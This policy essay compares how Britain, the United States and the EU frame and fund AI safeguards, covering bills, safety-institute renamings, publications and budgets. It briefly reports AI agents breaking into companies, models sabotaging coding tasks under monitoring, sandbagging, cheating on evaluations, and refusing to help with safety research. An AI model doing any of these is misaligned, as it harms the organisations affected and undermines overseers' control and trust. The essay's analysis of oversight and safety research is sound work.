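With no AI bill to amend, members of Parliament turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates rules for companies that run essential services such as energy, water and health. Officials had long linked AI with cyber security. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) describes how British policymakers scrambled to fit AI into existing cyber security policy after ChatGPT appeared. In a debate on the bill recorded by Westminster Brief, a government speaker blamed attacks on "criminals and hostile state actors".

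Under such an introduction, the claim predicts a bill about attackers. Many of the proposals did concern them. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reported on amendments that would reduce the government's dependence on technology from hostile states and make regulated AI services prove that they could neither conduct nor support attacks. Others were about the systems:

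- In February 2026 the Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should record new kinds of failure in autonomous systems, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).
- *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP tabled in the Commons, would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in a "security or operational emergency". The word "operational" covers a fault with no attacker.
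- In the Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether the bill covered chatbots at all, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

In September, peers pressed for an AI "kill switch" to protect national security, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). A mandatory kill switch is a safeguard on the AI system itself, so in this case national security language helped to promote the kind of safeguard that critics expect it to displace.

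Narayan said in an October statement that the government was considering how the bill could protect against both "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including through reports of near misses. The statement also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment that, as Smith describes it, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. Smith objected that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it.

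How far these powers reach depends on the bill's subject. Smith explains that a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. A model that gives bad advice to people at home would not bring its developer under the rules in this way. Ministers must also consult industry and write detailed regulations before the changes take effect, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

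A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee of MPs opened its account of the dangers with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. It then listed ten gaps in British safeguards, few of which concern only rogue actors. Controls on models inside the developer and a power to halt deployment are system-directed. Independent checks, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection help against both kinds of harm. Starting with the warning did not narrow the committee's list, but the committee can only make recommendations and does not have to choose between them or pay for them.

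### Legal powers or framing?

| | United States (federal) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over defence and national security | Extensive | Limited, because member states keep most of them | Extensive |
| General duty to assess loss of control in commercial frontier models | None | Yes, for models with systemic risk | None |
| AI used for defence | Agencies must keep it controllable | Outside the AI Act | Ministry of Defence has its own rules on dependable AI |

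The EU's safeguards may reflect its legal powers, so the EU column does not prove that calmer language produces better safeguards. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Commission has no intelligence agency that could run a classified hacking test. Its strongest power is over the market, where regulators ask whether a product is safe. If the EU had a defence department and an equivalent of the NSA, its officials might have written something closer to Trump's order.

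Legal powers limit what a government can do, but they don't fully explain which safeguards it chooses. The EU has ways to act against outsiders. It controls exports of sensitive technology through its trade powers, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed using cyber security law to keep high-risk foreign suppliers out of critical networks. The Code could have covered only weapons and hacking, but it also covers loss of control. Congress has not used its commerce power for this purpose.

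Britain is the better test of the claim because Parliament can legislate on both product safety and defence. The timing seems to support the claim, since ministers promised a frontier bill in July 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to stress security, and still had no bill in December 2026. But Reynolds's stated reason for the lack of a bill was access to American models, which would have concerned even a government that never mentioned enemies. When ministers did begin to address loss of control, they did it in a security bill, after AI agents had broken into real companies. The security label seems to have determined which law could include the safeguard, and therefore that it would protect operators of essential services and their customers before anyone else.

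## What changed when the safety institutes were renamed

Britain and the United States each have a small government body that tests AI models, and both governments renamed theirs in 2025. Each body kept much of its organisation while ministers changed how they described it, so the renamings allow a comparison that word counts cannot. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

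### What Kyle kept and what he dropped

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023, with both safety and security in its scope. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its first evaluations. The table compares them with what Kyle told Parliament in February 2025.

| Area in 2023 | What it included | Kyle's position in 2025 |
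|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation and weapons | Kept and listed first, with fraud and child sexual abuse added by name |
| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm, effects on democracy | "Bias or freedom of speech" excluded, the rest not mentioned |
| System safety and security | Whether a model's safeguards withstand attack | Not mentioned separately |
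| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-copying, adapting to human attempts to intervene | Described as a risk for the future |

Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and promised closer cooperation with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the intelligence community.

Kyle's account of the change shifted within ten days. The UK government's 14 February press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him on protecting citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". It does not mention systems that go wrong by themselves. On 24 February, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, citing the first International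 AI Safety Report. He made the same point that day in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and called the institute critical to dealing with this risk. Ministers had not dropped loss of control as a concern, though a reader of the press release alone would have concluded that they had.

Critics concentrated on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's social effects, warned that the narrower scope could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the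 UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses and are risky for military and intelligence use.

Ministers replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In the written statement, Kyle claimed that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always" held. That does not match the 2023 document, which gave societal impacts as much prominence as weapons, or Sunak's promise that the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Kyle also said other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

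Bias is usually a system failure, so its removal supports the claim about adversary framing, though the removal may have had a different cause. The Center for AI Policy suggested that "AI safety" had come to include ideas such as emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A government that wanted good relations with Trump had a reason to drop bias and free speech whether or not it was worried about criminals.

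### What AISI published

If the new name had drawn researchers away from studying system failure, their publications should reflect the change. UK AISI's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 before the renaming and 72 after. The table groups them into the same categories as the safeguards, based on their titles and summaries. Tests of hacking, persuasion, self-copying and escape from a test environment count as two-purpose, which lowers the system-directed total.

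| Kind of post | Before (12 months) | After (20 months) |
|---|---|---|
| System-directed | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
| Two-purpose | 4 (16%) | 15 (21%) |
| Outsider-directed | 1 (4%) | 11 (15%) |
| Partnerships, methods, general surveys | 18 (72%) | 27 (38%) |

Posts on system-directed work grew in number and as a share of all posts. Work on hostile users also grew, including a way to measure how much models help fraudsters. The 2025 and 2026 posts include tests of whether monitoring catches a coding agent that sabotages its task, and of whether researchers can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Another post reported cheating in each of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability.

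The break-ins of summer 2026 cannot explain most of the growth, since 14 of the 19 system-directed posts had appeared by the end of June that year. The growth also does not depend on the three softer cases, which are about how chatbots treat ordinary people (whether they admit to being AI, flatter their users or misinform voters). Without them, 16 posts remain.

There are two reasons not to credit the renaming with the growth. The institute was new in 2024 and used its blog largely to announce partnerships, tools and staff, so almost any later period would contain more research. Some of the research was under way before the renaming. In August 2024 the institute announced a series of projects on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), focused on loss of control and autonomy. The sorting is also rough, because it counts a post that took a week the same as one that took a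 year.

Less than a month after the renaming, UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. In May 2025 it published a research agenda with alignment and control as one of three priorities, according to the trade association techUK (2025). Its alignment team said that it aimed to reduce risks from systems that pursue a harmful course of action and "are not under human control", and that it regarded this as a matter of both safety and security.

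One example of such work is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two models often refused to help with the research. The test involved no hostile user, so a government that cared only about perpetrators would have had no reason to fund it.

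The work that Kyle excluded is harder to trace because the institute had not published much of it. None of the 25 earlier posts is mainly about bias or discrimination. That lends some support to Hogarth's account of what the institute did, but not to the claim that its remit had always been the same. Other research on social effects continued under the new name, including a pilot study of productivity at work. The cut therefore removed one subject that the institute had promised to study but had apparently not started on.

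### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick's remit went further than Kyle's. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his predecessors of using security language to bring in regulation, whereas critics of adversary framing fear that it crowds regulation out. The statement gives CAISI six tasks:

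- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry with voluntary standards;
- test models, by agreement with their developers, for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- compare American and adversary systems and follow international competition in AI;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
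- defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

None of the six tasks mentions loss of control. The task that comes closest to addressing a model's own behavior is the search for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", which Lutnick assigned only for systems built by adversaries. The list doesn't explicitly cover an American model that learned to deceive its overseers through a fault in training. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to include risks for which the evidence is still thin, as it was for loss of control in June 2025. The same word could now favor including loss of control, since the break-ins of 2026 demonstrated that models can do harm nobody asked for.

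Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson argued that testing both domestic and foreign models showed that the administration saw security and innovation as compatible. He said lawmakers still needed to give CAISI enough money and authority. Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

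Carvao's reading fits the text better, but adversaries explain only part of the change. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, with some testing of safety and vulnerabilities to continue. In this account, rivals matter mostly as competitors. Slides from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), list the five focus areas that CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented in March 2026: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, protecting American AI from adversaries, and "secure deployment". A study of system failure would fit naturally only under the last of these.

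### What CAISI published

The American sample is smaller. Its 24 items, dated from mid-2024 to November 2026, are the institute's entries on NIST's news list, an earlier announcement of draft guidance, and the posts on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*.

| Kind of item | Before June 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| System-directed | 0 | 3 |
| Two-purpose | 2 | 3 |
| Outsider-directed | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | 0 | 5 |
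| Agreements, methods, cooperation | 1 | 7 |

System-directed work did not shrink here either. The sample has no such items from before the renaming and three from after it. Two are blog posts about models that cheat on tests of AI agents, and the third is a set of practices for handling incidents, from October 2026. Both outsider-directed items from before the renaming are drafts of the same guidance on preventing misuse, which the institute wrote under Biden. So the institute put much of its early published effort into countering hostile users while it still had "safety" in its name.

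The biggest change is in whose models the US government reports on. Before the renaming, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since then, every named model with an evaluation on NIST's list has been Chinese: two from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, which CAISI and AISI tested together for hacking ability. These evaluations are hard to classify as safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers security and censorship, but it also compares performance, cost and popularity, which are more useful to a buyer or a trade official than to a safety engineer.

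Officials chose which evaluations to publish. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40, the Miami Herald reported, so it has not published most of its testing. Chinese developers release many models for anyone to download, and the government can test and discuss those without needing the developers' permission. An American company that hands over an unreleased model expects confidentiality. This difference would make evaluations of Chinese models more likely to be published even if nobody in Washington saw China as an adversary.

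### CAISI in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for tests before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. CAISI also has a new director, Chris Fall, who took over after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, was reportedly forced out within four days.

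A month later the White House limited what CAISI could publish. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, the instruction came amid fears that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

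Here, secrecy driven by fear of misuse reduced outside checking. The objection to that secrecy also relied on the threat from adversaries. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 30 June to ask for publication to resume. He argued that CAISI's public findings had warned businesses off unsafe Chinese models, and he praised the NSA's expertise (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

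The pause was at most partial. CAISI later published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the joint test of Kimi K3 and an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. NIST lists no comparable report from those months on an American model, although American models were the ones that had alarmed officials.

Trump's order also shifted authority over testing from CAISI to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, to set the threshold for which models the voluntary scheme covers. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd. The practical effect is uncertain. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the scheme was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, CAISI's methods may survive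 under other agencies' authority.

In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

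In October, CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), although its unchanged remit does not mention such work. The guidance sets out ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or "any adversarial source". It advises developers to monitor for unexpected activity, be able to shut the agent down, and verify containment before letting it resume. An intelligence agency thus helped to write safeguards against harm that involves no adversary, which counts against the prediction that security agencies will look only for intruders. However, the guidance is voluntary and came after the summer's break-ins.

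Congress may write CAISI's remit into law. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give CAISI a statutory basis, though members left funding open. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would also rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023.

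### Why the American case fits better

The American case fits the claim better than the British one. Lutnick's remit names adversaries repeatedly and omits loss of control. The published evaluations turned to Chinese models, and officials cited the danger of misuse to justify keeping other results private. For more than a year after the renaming, the only clearly system-directed items in the sample were two blog posts about cheating. In Britain, Kyle's announcement put criminals and hostile states first, but the institute then published far more about deception, sabotage and oversight than it had before. The exclusion of bias is the only part of the British case that supports the claim.

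Even in the American case, the match between blaming adversaries and the safeguards built is weak evidence that one caused the other. Lutnick mainly complained about regulation and wanted American firms to win, so he might have written much the same remit without mentioning adversaries. The available evidence also doesn't cover CAISI's private tests, which may include checking American models for deception.

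The institutes' new names are a poor guide to their work. Britain put "security" in its institute's title but expanded work on system failure. The United States chose "standards and innovation", which doesn't suggest an enemy, but adopted the more adversary-focused remit of the two. Ministers can change a name quickly and often do so for an outside audience, such as Washington, industry or voters, while research projects take years and tend to continue after the name changes. The switch from CAISI to CAISSI is the clearest example, because it altered every mention of AI in the remit but none of the tasks.

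## Where the money goes, by cause of harm

Budgets show what governments were prepared to pay for, which may differ from what the institutes' staff chose to publish. This section classifies each item of spending by what the money buys, whatever reason a minister gave for it. A body that works on both misuse and system failure counts as two-purpose unless its accounts separate the two. Amounts are in their original currencies and are not adjusted for inflation.

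### A European tender in six lots

The clearest published breakdown comes from the European Commission, whose AI Office sought contractors in 2025 to help it assess general-purpose models and divided the work by type of risk. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. SamuelK (2025) listed the value of each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

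| Lot | Value | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | €1.80m | Outsider-directed | Someone must want the weapon. |
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | Two-purpose | A model may attack networks for a criminal or in error. |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | System-directed | It covers deceptive models and models that are hard to control. |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | Two-purpose | A propagandist could direct it, or a model could mislead people unprompted. |
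| Sociotechnical risks | €1.20m | System-directed | Bias and discrimination usually arise without anyone intending them. |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08m | Two-purpose | Testers can use it to look for either kind of harm. |

The weapons lot and the loss-of-control lot are worth the same amount. Contractors on the five risk lots do similar work, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). They hold workshops to model how harm could happen, build tests that only the Commission will see, and brief officials on new models and incidents. The amount of each task varies by lot, so two lots worth the same amount may not produce the same number of tests.

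Nearly half the money is in two-purpose lots, and the result depends on how they are counted.

| Treatment of the two-purpose lots | Outsider-directed | System-directed | Two-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | €1.80m (20%) | €3.00m (33%) | €4.28m (47%) |
| Added to system-directed | €1.80m (20%) | €7.28m (80%) | – |
| Added to outsider-directed | €6.08m (67%) | €3.00m (33%) | – |

Because the two-purpose lots can be counted either way, a critic could truthfully report that two-thirds of the tender concerns hostile people, and a defender that four-fifths of it helps against system failure. Counting those lots separately is the least misleading method, because a hacking test shows what a model can do but not whether it tends to do it unprompted. The classification of the sociotechnical lot is also debatable, because it includes threats to free speech, which can involve a censor.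 If that lot counted as two-purpose, the share aimed only at system failure would fall to 20%, the same as the share for weapons.

The European Commission raised its estimate by €250,000 to €9.33 million in the formal call of July 2025. Even if the whole increase had gone to the weapons lot, that lot's share would have risen only from 20% to 22%.

Testers may be the scarce resource, judging by who won the contracts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year contract worth about €600,000 a year to the whole consortium at its listed value. The Commission also hired one of the consortium's subcontractors, EquiStamp, in late 2025 to help its regulators judge the risks of powerful models, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The newspaper named METR and Epoch AI as contractors on loss of control. SecureBio (2026), a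 consortium member, had already won a contract to build biological threat tests for CAISI in Washington. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work. When the same few organisations serve several governments and work on several risks, extra money for one risk can take their time away from another.

The tender is from a single moment, so it cannot show change over time, but it is a benchmark for what officials buy when the rules they enforce cover both weapons and loss of control. It is also only part of EU spending. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funds work on robust and trustworthy AI, much of it system-directed. But enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, including the stop-button requirement, depends mostly on national regulators. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, said in 2025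 that "most member states are almost broke". Those rules could go unenforced for lack of money even if governments never blamed outside adversaries.

### British grants before and after the renaming

Britain allows a comparison over time, because ministers announced several grant schemes on either side of February 2025, when Kyle renamed AISI.

| Scheme | Announced | Amount | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
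| Systemic safety grants | May 2024 | £8.5m | Two-purpose | They fund research on how society can withstand deepfakes and cyberattacks as well as AI failures. |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | November 2024 | £8.2m | Mainly outsider-directed | Ministers founded it to counter hostile states' use of AI. |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | Two-purpose | It covers safeguards against misuse as well as control and alignment. |
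| Alignment Project | July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | £27m | System-directed | It funds research on making AI act as its developers intend. |

| | Before the renaming | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced | £16.7m | £32m |
| System-directed | £0 | £27m |
| System-directed share | 0% | 84% |
| Share if two-purpose schemes count as system-directed | 51% | 100% |

Both the amount and the share rose after the government put "security" in the institute's name, regardless of how one counts the schemes with two purposes. The laboratory complicates the claim in another way, because ministers were already founding bodies to counter hostile states when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

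Some of the £27 million is not public money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI and names Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, foundations, and Canadian and Australian bodies among the other funders. The government did not say how much of the remaining £21.4 million was its own. Even a share of only £5 million would be an increase, because it had put nothing into purely system-directed grant schemes before the renaming.

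The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, with an average of about £450,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute set the maximum at £1 million. Ministers justified the fund on grounds of public trust and did not cite an enemy. Narayan called alignment research a way past one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI. If officials can fund work on AI systems themselves under a different justification, then talk elsewhere about enemies has not displaced it.

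### AISI's own budget

Grants are small beside what AISI spends on its own staff and tests. Ministers gave its predecessor, a government taskforce on frontier AI, an initial £100 million in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) later planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years. The £240 million for those four years was meant to "maintain current operations", but £60 million a year is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget in cash terms, and the cut is larger after inflation.

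AISI's budget also shrank relative to other AI spending. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, which also included up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, planned to raise its budget for AI research from £143 million in 2026/27 to £397 million in 2029/30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. For each pound spent on that research, AISI would have had 42 pence at the start of the period and 15 pence at the end. Some of the research may concern safety, so this is an upper estimate of the fall. A preference for growth explains the fall better than talk of outside adversaries does, since the extra money was for AI research and British companies.

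On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, changed the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package, including four security items, to keep the country safe "from hostile threats".

| Item | Amount | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Mainly outsider-directed | It detects and treats dangerous pathogens, and leaves the behaviour of AI models alone. |
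| AI Security Institute | £120m | Two-purpose | It tests for misuse and for system failure. |
| Vulnerability centre | £70m | Two-purpose | A repaired flaw stops a criminal or a stray AI agent. |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Two-purpose | It improves defences against any intruder. |

The four items total £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) compares this with £621 million for all the listed items in the package. Of the £415 million, 40% is mainly outsider-directed, 60% is two-purpose and none is purely system-directed. The label on the biosecurity money is debatable because better pathogen detection also helps against natural outbreaks, but the money fits neither of the other categories.

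AISI's £120 million includes some system-directed work, which can be roughly estimated from the mix of AISI's blog posts since the renaming. Of the 45 posts that fell into one of the three kinds, 19 were system-directed, 15 two-purpose and 11 outsider-directed. If spending followed the same pattern, about £51 million would go to system-directed work, and the whole package would be 47% outsider-directed, 41% two-purpose and 12% system-directed. Blog posts are a poor guide to project costs, so the 12% could easily be half or double the true figure.

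The October package fits the claim better than the grants do. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the package to concern over security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during testing. Those were system failures, yet the biggest item was for biosecurity, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described the package as largely a defence against health and security threats. But AISI's planned budget for 2026 to 2030 also rose, from £240 million to £360 million. The Treasury gave no years for the extra money. If AISI spends it evenly over the three years to March 2030, its budget will reach £100 million a year, the highest in its history as an institute. System-directed funding can rise while most of the new money goes elsewhere, as in the invented example of the official whose budget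 grows.

### What Washington pays for

The equivalent American body has far less money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the financial year ending in September 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Congress set the same limit for the year ending in September 2026, after Lutnick had renamed the body CAISI and dropped loss of control from its remit.

For 2026, Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI could therefore receive less than $10 million. AISI's £60 million for 2026/27 was worth about $80 million at the exchange rate Reuters used for the British package, roughly eight times CAISI's maximum.

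NIST's total budget rose 60%, from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026. Most of the increase was earmarks, money that members of Congress directed to particular projects, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. Excluding earmarks, the increase was 2%.

For 2027 the Trump administration asked for more testing money and a smaller agency.

| | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
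|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11.0m | $28.0m | +155% |
| NIST, without earmarks | $1,183.9m | $854.0m | −28% |
| CAISI's share of NIST | 0.9% | 3.3% | |

The $11.0 million is the base that NIST used for its request, slightly above the ceiling set by Congress.

Gates and Szakal, who work at NIST, say the extra $17 million is for helping American AI dominate foreign competitors, testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese frontier models and tracking AI progress. None of these purposes is system-directed, and only the cyber tests are two-purpose. The request doesn't break the money down by purpose, so the system-directed part could be zero. This is good evidence for the claim about shares but weaker evidence about amounts, because CAISI had little money for system-directed work before the request, and a larger staff could take on more of it later, as AISI's did.

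Members of Congress have been more willing than the administration to fund system-directed work, and some have used the language of rivalry to argue for it. In April 2026, a group of representatives asked for full funding of NIST's work on interpretability, testing and security, calling it critically important to keeping America's "edge" in AI (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also pressed for more money for both AI risk evaluation and the bureau that enforces export controls. People who ask for both kinds of safeguard do not seem to think the two compete for the same money.

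Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. At the committee meeting in June, he proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reported. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate bill. The same is true of the annual defence authorisation act. Carvão and colleagues scored the AI provisions in the 2026 act well on both national security and safety, but those provisions don't show how much money either will receive.

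Export controls cost more than testing even under Biden, although his officials wrote about loss of control in the 2023 order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had $191 million in 2024, about nineteen times the most the AI Safety Institute could receive. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the bureau also controls machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods. But if only a tenth of its budget had gone to AI chips, that would still have been almost twice the institute's maximum.

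### Defence research and the science agencies

Military and intelligence research agencies funded some of the earliest American work on how AI systems fail. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a system-directed programme on explainable AI, which tried to make models give reasons that a human operator could follow. In 2019 it announced a programme on protecting AI from inputs designed to fool it. This one is mainly outsider-directed, although a model that resists such inputs may also cope better with unusual situations that nobody created deliberately.

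In the same year the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme. Its researchers looked for hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model, such as a sticker that makes a camera system misread a road sign. The motive was to defend against outsiders, but the researchers had to inspect the model itself, and methods for finding planted flaws could also help find accidental ones. TrojAI therefore counts as two-purpose, because spending is classified here by what it buys.

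These programmes, like Trump's June memorandum, are evidence against the idea that an agency concerned about an adversary will consider only threats from that adversary. But their contracts mix several kinds of work, so any total by cause of harm would be a guess.

Civilian science is more exposed to cuts. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $10.9 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. That round was slightly larger than the AI Safety Institute's funding ceiling for 2024, and all of it was system-directed. For 2027 the science agencies, chiefly NASA and the NSF, face a proposed cut of 31%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Cuts on that scale would threaten AI safety research along with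 research in other fields, and a general wish to spend less on science explains them without reference to adversaries.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* includes a promise to invest in efforts to "counter Communist China", although its total is $670 million lower than the year before. Adversary framing could do the most damage to work on AI systems themselves when a budget is shrinking, because money for a named threat is then more likely to come out of something else.

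### Private and philanthropic money

Governments may spend little on system-directed research because others already pay for it. In a single call in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, four times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. AI companies also pay for alignment research on their own models, and they have a commercial reason to, since customers will not buy an agent that ignores instructions. Companies have less reason to guard the public against pathogens, which might justify more government spending there.

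In Britain, the government's involvement in AI safety funding seems to have attracted private donors, rather than donors replacing public money. Ministers announced the Alignment Project with about £15 million, and the total grew to £27 million as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. The NSF programme also combined public and philanthropic money, and government involvement seems to have attracted donors there too. The American figures are harder to interpret, because Open Philanthropy funded AI safety for years before Congress gave the subject a budget line. Congress may have spent less for that reason, or it may simply not have cared.

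Private money also has limits as a substitute for public funding. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of a fund for studying whether models like its own can be kept under control. AISI runs the fund and an outside advisory board helps guide it, which reduces the risk that a donor will steer the research. However, one board member works at Google DeepMind. Donors cannot require a company to hand over an unreleased model. A company can also abandon a commitment. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

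The companies' support for British projects goes mostly to preventing misuse. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project and about 18 times as much, £100 million in computing and model credits, to the new biosecurity laboratory. Anthropic offered the laboratory up to another £100 million. EconoTimes pointed out that the laboratory contributions are resources and services, and giving away use of its own model costs a company much less than a customer would pay. OpenAI's contribution to the laboratory therefore costs it less than 18 times its Alignment Project pledge, but probably still more than the pledge itself.

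### What the figures leave out

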